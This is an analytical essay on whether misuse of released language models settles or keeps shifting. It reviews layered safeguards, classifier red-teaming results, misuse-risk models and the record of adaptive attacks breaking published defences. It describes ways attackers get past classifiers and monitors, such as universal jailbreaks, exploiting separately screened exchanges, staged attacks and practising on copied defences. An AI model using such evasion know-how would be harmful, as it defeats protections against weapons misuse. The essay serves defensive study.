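# Whether the contest between jailbreakers and defenders of deployed language models settles down

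## The contest around a released model, and what it would mean for it to settle

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to get past its safeguards and obtain help that the model should refuse. Some jailbreaks unlock only one answer. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, so whoever finds it can reuse it or share it. Public websites were collecting and ranking jailbreaks by early 2023, and developers have since been patching the ones they hear about.

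A released model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it answers, can stay the same while the people trying to misuse it change, along with the filters, monitors and account rules that the developer runs around it. Researchers and developers disagree about where this leads. Misuse might fall to a low level and stay there, or the risk from the model might keep shifting in ways that are hard to predict. The answer affects how much a safety test before release is worth, since such a test only tries the model against the attackers of the time.

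### What changes after release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists the protections a developer might put around a hypothetical AI assistant. Refusal training, the only layer in the model's weights, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen users' messages and the assistant's answers, and block whatever they classify as harmful. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks privately, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what an amateur might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains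 the classifiers and the assistant on whatever it has found.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a real model, Claude Fable 5. In this approach, called "defense in depth", no single layer has to be perfect. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band the safety margin, and users experience it as false positives.

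Most of these layers can change within days or weeks. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after a suspension of nearly three weeks. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change in the other direction, an update that lets through many harmless biology requests the launch version blocked. Developers can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions doing so for models already in service.

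The weights usually change more slowly, because retraining a large model is expensive. Still, treating them as fixed is partly an assumption. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports testing known attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Nearly all the attacks on GPT-3.5 weakened around one update in February, and their success continued to fluctuate slightly afterwards, perhaps because OpenAI kept adjusting the model without announcing it. An outsider who sees an attack stop working often cannot tell whether the developer changed the weights, a filter or the system prompt.

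Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are the opposite case, because the developer no longer controls the weights after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can cheaply strip out the refusals and disable the other layers of defense, and that the developer can no longer repair anything. The contest discussed here therefore requires a hosted model, whose defender can still respond to attacks.

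### Why fixed weights do not fix the risk

Suppose the weights and every safeguard stayed fixed. Each possible request x would then have a fixed chance h(x) of getting harmful help from the system. If x makes up a share q(x) of all requests, the share of requests that end in harmful help is the sum of q(x) × h(x) over every x. This share can still change because users determine q, and some of them search for requests where h is high. A prompt that always defeats the safeguards adds nothing to the sum while nobody knows it, but may add a lot in the week after someone posts it on a forum.

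Releasing a model speeds up the search for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people can try to jailbreak a public model than one in a test laboratory, and that those who find and share jailbreaks need not be the ones who want to do harm with them.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a changing q affects a fixed detector. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, treated the language model as fixed, and trained a classifier on the first month alone. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Changes in which jailbreaks were popular were enough to cause this increase, since the threat model assumes attackers who do not know the detector exists. Much of the dataset is simulated, using votes on a sharing site to estimate which published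 jailbreaks people would have adopted.

An adaptive attacker, who knows or learns the defence and designs attacks to beat it, should do more damage. *CoDeL* (2026) gives a laboratory example from a related problem, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When the attacker learned and the defender stayed fixed, attack success rose from 27% to 66%. The figure does not carry over to jailbreaks of hosted chatbots, but in both cases the attacker searches for attacks that beat a fixed defence.

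Risk can also fall without any change to the weights. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), a trained guard placed in front of a frozen model cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%. The risk depends on other factors as well as the weights, and those factors can raise or lower it.

### Four quantities that could settle

People use "the contest settles" in at least four senses, which differ in what settles. People on both sides of the dispute sometimes switch between these senses.

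The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output, is often reported and easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only when they estimate comparable things under compatible assumptions about the attacker, the harmful requests and what counts as success, and when the judge that scores the answers is accurate enough. Retries alone can hide a real difference between two systems. An attack that works one time in a hundred will work at least once for about 63% of people who make a hundred independent tries. *Peer Pressure* declines to compare its own drop with another group's fall from 36.5% to 2.3%, because the two studies differ in what they attacked, how they counted and who judged.

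The time, skill and money needed to find a working jailbreak can change a lot while the success of the jailbreaks found hardly changes. AISI had expert red-teamers, who are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system and over 7 hours on the newer one, but the jailbreaks performed about equally well once found. Someone who tracked only success would therefore miss a roughly 40-fold increase in the time attackers needed.

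The misuse rate is the number of harmful uses that succeed in a given period, or their share of all use. It depends on how many people try, which no laboratory test measures. If a new classifier cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 2%, but the model's growing popularity raises attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 a month, successful misuses double from 100 a month to 200.

Expected harm weighs each success by the damage it does. Clymer and colleagues write it as

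R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to put in, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time t. Safeguards enter through p. Work that would have taken an attacker 60 days with an unguarded model takes 60 days plus whatever the attacker loses to evading safeguards. If the evasion costs another 60 days, and half of the remaining attackers give up in every 60-day stretch, then half of the successes disappear. On this account a higher attacker cost reduces harm only through the people who lose patience, so the same seven hours of expert work might deter nearly everyone or nearly no one.

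Attacks can also succeed more often while doing less damage. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other for three rounds. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, while its score on StrongREJECT, which grades how much real help an answer gives, fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

The damage a jailbreak does also depends on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, that jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would have zero capability gain, meaning it would add nothing to what attackers can do with existing tools.

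### Three ways it could go

In the years after release, any one of these quantities might behave in one of three ways. It might settle at a fixed level, as repairs catch up with the known jailbreaks and few new ones appear, so that each year looks much like the last in its details as well as its totals. It might be stationary, with new techniques replacing old ones indefinitely while the average rate stays the same. House fires in a large city are roughly like this, since nobody knows which house will burn but insurers can still set a premium. Or it might show open-ended drift, in which the average itself moves and has no level to return to.

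Past data predict future risk in the first two cases. Under a stationary contest, they predict only the average and the spread around it, not which technique comes next, but that is enough for many decisions. Under drift, the past average is a poor guide. One can extrapolate a smooth trend for a while, but not a jump.

The same attackers can produce either pattern, depending on what the defender does. In the data of Piet and colleagues, one popular jailbreak after another came to dominate the sample. As described above, the detector trained only once missed more jailbreaks over time. It missed about 4% over the whole period, against about 0.3% for a detector retrained every week on its own labels, with both set to flag one harmless request in a thousand. With weekly retraining, the contest looked close to stationary. This worked because the attacks changed slowly, and Piet and colleagues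 expect self-training to fail against a completely novel technique.

A long plateau in risk does not show that the contest has settled either, because risk could jump the following week. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which risk levels off after many months, then climbs to a second, higher plateau when a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold because serious misuse attempts take time, so the developer had time to respond. They describe the underlying model as a toy with very uncertain parameters, and the simulation cannot be used to estimate how often such jumps happen.

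A single benchmark also can't tell the three outcomes apart. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that running a fixed set of attacks against a fixed model describes attacker and defender at only one moment. Telling the outcomes apart requires repeating the same measurement over time, with attackers who are free to change their attacks.

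It is also worth keeping "stable" apart from "low". A thousand successful misuses every month for ever would be perfectly stationary.

### A simple exposure model

Suppose that new jailbreaks reach attackers independently of one another at a rate of L a month. Each stays open from its first use by an attacker until the developer repairs it, and this exposure time averages T months. If L and T are constant, the number of jailbreaks open at any moment eventually follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with mean L × T. This distribution depends only on the average exposure time, however much individual times vary. The chance that at least one jailbreak is open is 1 − e^(−LT).

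If two new jailbreaks appear each month (L = 2) and each takes an average of about three days to repair (T = 0.1), an average of 0.2 are open at once, and at least one is open about 18% of the time. Cutting the average repair time to one day lowers this to about 6%. Tripling the arrivals to six a month, with repairs still at three days, raises it to about 45%. Even in the original case, 86% of months bring at least one new jailbreak, so an attacker who can wait is much better off than one who has to strike on a particular day.

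Because T is an average, a few slow repairs can raise it substantially. If a developer fixes nineteen jailbreaks in a day each but takes six months to fix the twentieth, the average is about ten days, and with L = 2 at least one jailbreak is open nearly half of the time. Early evidence suggests that some jailbreaks do last much longer than others. *Do Anything Now* (2023) retested collected jailbreak prompts on a later version of GPT-3.5 and found that about 71% had dropped below a 10% success rate, while three prompts from smaller online communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

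A bounty programme lowers L when an outsider reports a jailbreak before any attacker uses it. Rapid response, which means quickly detecting new jailbreaks and updating the safeguards against them, lowers T. With open weights, T has no limit, so the number of usable jailbreaks grows by L every month.

The model leaves out a lot. A trivial jailbreak counts the same as a universal one. Arrivals are probably not independent, because one discovery tends to inspire variants. Nobody observes L and T directly, since a jailbreak its finder keeps secret goes unrecorded until someone else notices it.

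The model is still useful for showing what a forecast relies on. A developer that counts 24 new jailbreaks in a year would estimate L at 2 a month, give or take about 0.4, and if L is constant, that estimate also holds for next year. But if L was 1 for the first six months and 3 for the last six, the expected count is still 24 and the estimate is still 2, even though the developer now faces a rate of 3. Much of the dispute is about whether L and T fall as defenders learn, hold steady, or jump when attackers find a new kind of technique or a new model arrives.

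### The two main views

One view is that layered safeguards and fast repair can push misuse down to a low level and keep it there. Anthropic takes a similar position. It grants that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", but aims to make jailbreaks take a lot of effort and to find and fix the major ones before malicious users do. The other view is that attackers find a way around every repair, and each new model or capability gives them new weaknesses to exploit, so a low rate of misuse this year is weak evidence about the next. Both sides can cite the same AISI report, which records the 40-fold rise in expert effort and universal jailbreaks in every system AISI had tested.

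## The case that misuse settles at a low level

People who expect misuse to settle at a low level argue that models will remain breakable, but that serious misuse will take more effort than most attackers will make. A dangerous project, such as making a biological weapon, takes many detailed answers, so an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working from one question to the next. Layered safeguards make that kind of jailbreak hard to find. Using it also produces suspicious traffic, which gives the developer a chance to notice the attack, ban the account and fix the weakness. Most people who would like to misuse a model have limited skill and patience, so they give up or never start.

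Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks difficult and to discover them early, which are the middle steps of this argument. OpenAI has a similar plan to prevent its models from being used for hacking, combining refusal training with monitoring across its systems, according to Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). The evidence is much better for some steps of the argument than for others.

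### Why an attacker would need a reusable jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers a non-expert who wants to carry out a complex scientific process, such as producing a chemical weapon. This person cannot check the model's answers, so the answers have to be reliable. They also have to be specific and cover nearly every point where the person would otherwise get stuck. A jailbreak that unlocks one question in ten is of little use to someone who needs all ten. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous because it effectively gives the attacker a model without safeguards.

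Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of N sequential steps. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and gets partial information otherwise. If the process required a detailed answer at every step, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. This simple calculation overstates how well the safeguards work, because someone stuck on one step can rephrase the question, read a textbook or ask another model.

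Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in January 2024 with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, also relies on attackers needing many queries. It assumes that a small group of non-experts would need at least hundreds, and possibly thousands, to get substantial help with a biological weapon. In a footnote, Greenblatt considers the possibility that a model helps mainly by supplying a few excellent ideas, in which case as few as 1 to 30 queries could be dangerous. He doubts that such use would help much, but says this might be a crux. It probably is, because detection and bans work best on attackers who keep coming back. Clymer and colleagues concede that their method is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

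Hacking differs from biological misuse because the harm builds up gradually. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not vastly better than they are does damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Redwood Research suggests that a developer who wants to keep damages under $100 million may only need to ensure that no more than 100,000 harmful queries get through. Screening of each query can therefore be less reliable than in biology. This reasoning would fail for a model that could carry out attacks no human hacker could.

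### How the classifiers work

The main evidence that layered defenses can make a reusable jailbreak hard to develop comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Anthropic starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow and forbid. The constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

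A language model without refusal training then writes questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles. They also have a model invent new attacks and add a large pool of ordinary, harmless conversations. They train two classifiers on all this material.

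The input classifier reads the user's message. As the model writes its answer, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there. The list of allowed content is meant to reduce false positives.

Because the training data is synthetic, the developer can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. The optimists' claim that each discovery improves the defence depends on this kind of quick update.

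### The 2025 trial

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate is partly based on self-reported hours.

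A question counted as answered if the reply had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak had benefited from a bug that kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

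The result is weaker than it sounds, because this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it impossible to sell. Participants could also collect their money for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to develop a partial success further. The scoring also had errors in the attackers' favour, because some of the best-scoring reports earned points with long, rambling answers that Sharma and colleagues consider much less useful than an unrestricted model's.

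Anthropic then built a cheaper version to block chemical weapons requests, using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on live traffic and 23.7% to computing costs. However, the paper reports no human red-teaming of this version. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming were spent on an earlier system, so the paper left open whether one system could resist skilled people while refusing few harmless requests.

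### What the first generation missed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the answer was no for the first generation. They built their own version of the two-classifier system, set it to refuse few harmless requests, and had red-teamers try to get answers to eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. In 695,000 attempts, the red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half of an unrestricted model's detail. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and the red-teamers reported that those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

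Many of the weaknesses came from screening the two sides of a conversation separately. The output classifier never reads the question, so it can pass an answer that looks harmless alone but is clearly harmful next to the question. Attacks of this kind also left the attacker with a noticeably less capable model. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but two of the attack methods lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two lowered scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that weaken the model even less.

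### The 2026 version

Their first change was to replace the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities but required 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

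The final system replaces the small classifier with something cheaper still. While a language model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a single score,

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering it.

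The probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high. It refuses about 0.05% of exchanges, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. The probe can be set to flag too much, because most users whose requests it escalates never notice.

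Cunningham and colleagues report the following results for the four systems:

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
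| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with example questions, scoring guides and rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail.

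The reduction in added computing is large and well supported. Anthropic, where all the authors work, puts the added computing at about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is harder to judge because the researchers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and a simple Poisson calculation gives a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and between campaigns the researchers replaced half the questions and changed how they paid for results.

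Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Still, a false-positive rate near one in 2,000 is low enough for a commercial service, and it removes the main objection to the 2025 trial.

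According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers therefore seem able to stop a motivated participant with a few dozen hours, but a sufficiently skilled team can still get through and could pass on what it finds. Misuse will stay low only if other safeguards deal with the jailbreaks such teams discover.

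### What three layers add up to

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and two of the layers add no protection.

Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses makes this calculation far too low. Suppose 1% of attacks beat all three layers for some shared reason, the layers fail independently on the other 99%, and each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. About 1.1% of attacks then get through, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent. Nearly all of these come from the shared weakness, so making one layer better at catching other attacks would hardly help.

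Sharma and colleagues measured how layers combine, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. A model with only refusal training gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of what the input classifier had missed, which suggests that the two often failed on different attacks. In the later trial, however, the attacks that mattered got past both classifiers in a similar pair.

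Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the scores of two separate classifiers matched each other more closely than the probe's scores matched those of either kind of classifier they compared it with. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the two classifiers needed more compute. The probe was trained on much the same examples, but it uses the model's activations instead of the text. Adding a layer that uses different information therefore seems to help more than adding another layer of the same kind.

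The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists safeguards that differ even more from one another, including limits on what a model can do and controls on who can use it. No prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks, and a user who gets past a text classifier still has to pass an identity check.

All these figures describe fixed sets of attacks, and an attacker who finds one of the 1% that beat every layer can reuse it. Researchers have also defeated layered pipelines with staged attacks, which overcome the layers one at a time.

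### Catching attackers through repeated use

Redwood Research proposes a way to catch attackers, on the assumption that individual models and monitors will remain easy to fool. The developer would leave dangerous biology out of the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to users who have shown a passport or similar identification. Several different monitors would score each query, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the developer would ban the user and inform the police. It would also permanently ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak.

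Suppose the staff can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and that a skilled attacker's harmful query lands in that group just 5% of the time. If the project needs 100 queries, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Even a very unreliable monitor can reliably catch an attacker who has to get past it a hundred times. With only ten queries, the chance of detection is just 40%, so the result depends heavily on how many queries the attacker is assumed to need.

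The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, but a jailbreak designed to fool the monitors may fool them every time. In the worst case, the monitors would always catch 5% of attackers and never catch the other 95%. The average catch rate per query would still be 5%, but the chance of catching a given attacker over the whole project would also be only 5%. Redwood Research recognises that its plan fails if someone can consistently beat both the model and the monitors, but argues that finding such an attack takes many tries and that the failed ones would get the user banned first.

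That answer is reasonable if attackers have to practise on the real system, but they may be able to do part of this work elsewhere, for instance on a copy of the defences built from open-weight models. Redwood Research would let its own red team do the same, and would count the plan as a success only if several such teams each faced a very high chance of being caught when making about 50 varied bioterrorism queries.

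Large numbers of attackers cause a separate problem. With 200 independent attackers, each with a 0.6% chance of escape, an average of 1.2 would succeed. For this case, Redwood Research proposes that if more than three police investigations into attempted bioweapon construction are open at once, the developer must make the monitoring much more reliable or shut the service down. This rule only helps if the developer detects enough attempts to know it is under attack.

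Bans work poorly without identity checks, which Redwood Research thinks may be impractical for a developer's main service, the one hackers would use. The developer could instead estimate the total damage from misuse and introduce identity checks once it became too high.

Detection is supposed to improve the defence as well as remove attackers. Redwood Research suggests a system that reads jailbreak forums, tests what people post there and produces new training examples for the monitors, with a human approving each update. This system would not help against a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret and the monitors miss.

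### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

A developer can't tell whether a model is safe to release just from knowing that a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), using the British Ministry of Defence's definition, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Some safety cases argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, but Clymer and colleagues assume a model that could, so their case has to rest on the safeguards.

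Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer tracks how many each person has obtained over time. Bans would constantly interrupt the test, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty.

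The developer then converts these records into delays for a real attacker. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker would make per day with an unguarded model, and let E(r) be the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. The model assumes that

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after a given amount of time. In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later.

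For example, an attacker might need 90 answers, at three a day, to have a 10% chance of causing large-scale harm. This would take 30 days with an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards added 120 days in total, it would take 150. Under the earlier assumption that half of the remaining attackers give up every 60 days, about 71% would last until day 30, but only 18% until day 150. The safeguards would therefore stop three-quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have obtained all 90 answers.

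A universal jailbreak changes the result because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding it takes 20 days and it then works on every request, the attacker finishes on day 50, when 56% of attackers are still trying. If it is available free on a forum, E(r) is close to zero and the safeguards have almost no effect. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, since some people would succeed anyway, and compares the remainder with the level of risk it has decided to accept.

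The red team keeps working after release, for months at a time, and may use anything an amateur attacker could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Each new result changes E(r) and therefore the estimated risk. If the estimate for the coming month approaches the limit, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call arbitrary. It is well within the three months that risk took to cross the threshold in their simulation.

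### The assumptions behind the estimate

The estimate covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer needs expert judgement to show that the assistant does not add unacceptable risk by helping anyone else. The red-teamers must be at least as capable and determined as the novice attackers they stand in for, so Clymer and colleagues would pay them well for successes and bar them from owning shares in the company.

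The estimate also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks, and that safeguards affect attackers only by slowing them down. The last assumption probably makes the estimate too pessimistic, since some people would also worry about being arrested. *Securing AI through defense in depth*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats risk to the attacker as a deterrent alongside difficulty and expense.

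Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Choosing a value is hardest for the number of attempts, which their model keeps fixed even when a universal jailbreak becomes public. A widely shared jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried otherwise. The developer could allow for this by assuming more attempts upfront, but would have to guess how many. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

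The result depends most obviously on how soon attackers give up. If half of those remaining quit every year instead of every 60 days, 94% would still be trying on day 30 in the example above, and 75% on day 150. The same safeguards, with the same red-team results, would then stop only about a fifth of attackers instead of three-quarters. Red-teaming can measure how long it takes to evade a safeguard, but the estimates of attackers' patience come from surveys of experts.

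## The case that the arms race has no end

People who expect the contest to continue forever usually rely on four claims. Nobody can list every prompt a model might receive, so a developer cannot check them all before release. Attackers move after the defender and can design an attack to get past the defence they find. Better models make attacks easier to find by automating the search. A developer cannot keep tightening its filters, because tighter filters block more legitimate work.

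These claims might support the weak conclusion that developers will always have new jailbreaks to find and fix. They might instead support the strong conclusion that the risk from a released model is unpredictable, so past misuse is a poor guide to future misuse. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, seems to have the weak conclusion in mind. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, he says that defenders are "fighting a losing battle and always will be", though he thinks the battle is worth fighting. One of his colleagues calls writing safeguard standards "a bit of a whack-a-mole", because nobody can foresee everything a person might try.

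### Why nobody can check every prompt

Research on attacks against image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, began with a narrow problem in which an attacker very slightly changes a picture that the classifier gets right until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example, and they usually limit the change, for instance to 8 steps out of 255 in the brightness of each pixel.

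Attacks on language models have no such limit on how much the input can change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the limit made sense for images because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. But a language model should never give certain kinds of help, whatever the prompt, so any text could be an attack.

Researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change to a picture will fool an image classifier, even when there are too many possible changes to list. The number of possible prompts is therefore not the main difficulty in defending language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, while a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^3780 permitted versions if each of its 3,072 brightness values can move up to 8 steps either way. The proofs for pictures are possible because the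 limit on changes is precise, but they typically cover only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Rando and colleagues see little hope of defences based on principles of this kind for language models.

The first claim is therefore true, so a developer cannot prove a model safe by testing every prompt. But attackers can't try every prompt either, so the claim does not show that they will find the ones that work. If one prompt in a trillion worked, an attacker guessing at random a thousand times a day would need nearly three million years on average to find one. Real attackers do far better than this, but only experiments can show how much better.

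A developer can also check answers instead of prompts. Some researchers think this makes jailbreaks easier to stop than adversarial images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

### The record of image defences

The best evidence for the second claim, that attackers adapt, comes from image classifiers. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that a training method protected classifiers against two known attacks. The following month, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence, which had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from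 95% to 0.5%.

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. Against an attacker who did, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Two of the ten caught at least 98% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker who knew about them got past both every time and had to change the pictures only about 10% more.

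Attackers usually create adversarial examples using the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless. The classifiers could still make the same mistakes, and the researchers found other ways to trigger them, breaking six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

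Athalye and colleagues did not break every defence. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right, held up about as well as its inventors had claimed, though the classifier was still right on only 47% of attacked pictures in one standard test. The researchers also left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attackers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all thirteen defences they tried. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one, so they did not select only the failures. Many of the inventors had tested their defence with an attack built for an earlier one, without adapting it.

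Something similar has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences one at a time, using ample computing power without trying to measure how much they needed. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

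### What a provider can do that a published defence could not

Proponents infer that the safeguards around hosted models will fail as the published defences in image research did. Critics usually reply that the researchers who broke those defences had advantages a real attacker would lack. A provider can hide its classifiers, watch accounts and repair weaknesses, and none of this was possible with the published defences.

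Hiding the classifiers matters because attackers in the image studies usually had full access to the model and its defence. This was a fair test, since the inventors claimed their defences would survive it, but users of a hosted model see neither its weights nor its classifiers' scores. Still, hiding a detector does not always protect it. Carlini and Wagner found that attackers who knew the type of detector they faced, but could not see the detector itself, could still get past it by practising on a similar one they had trained themselves. Copying a commercial provider's classifiers would be harder, because the attacker lacks the provider's training data.

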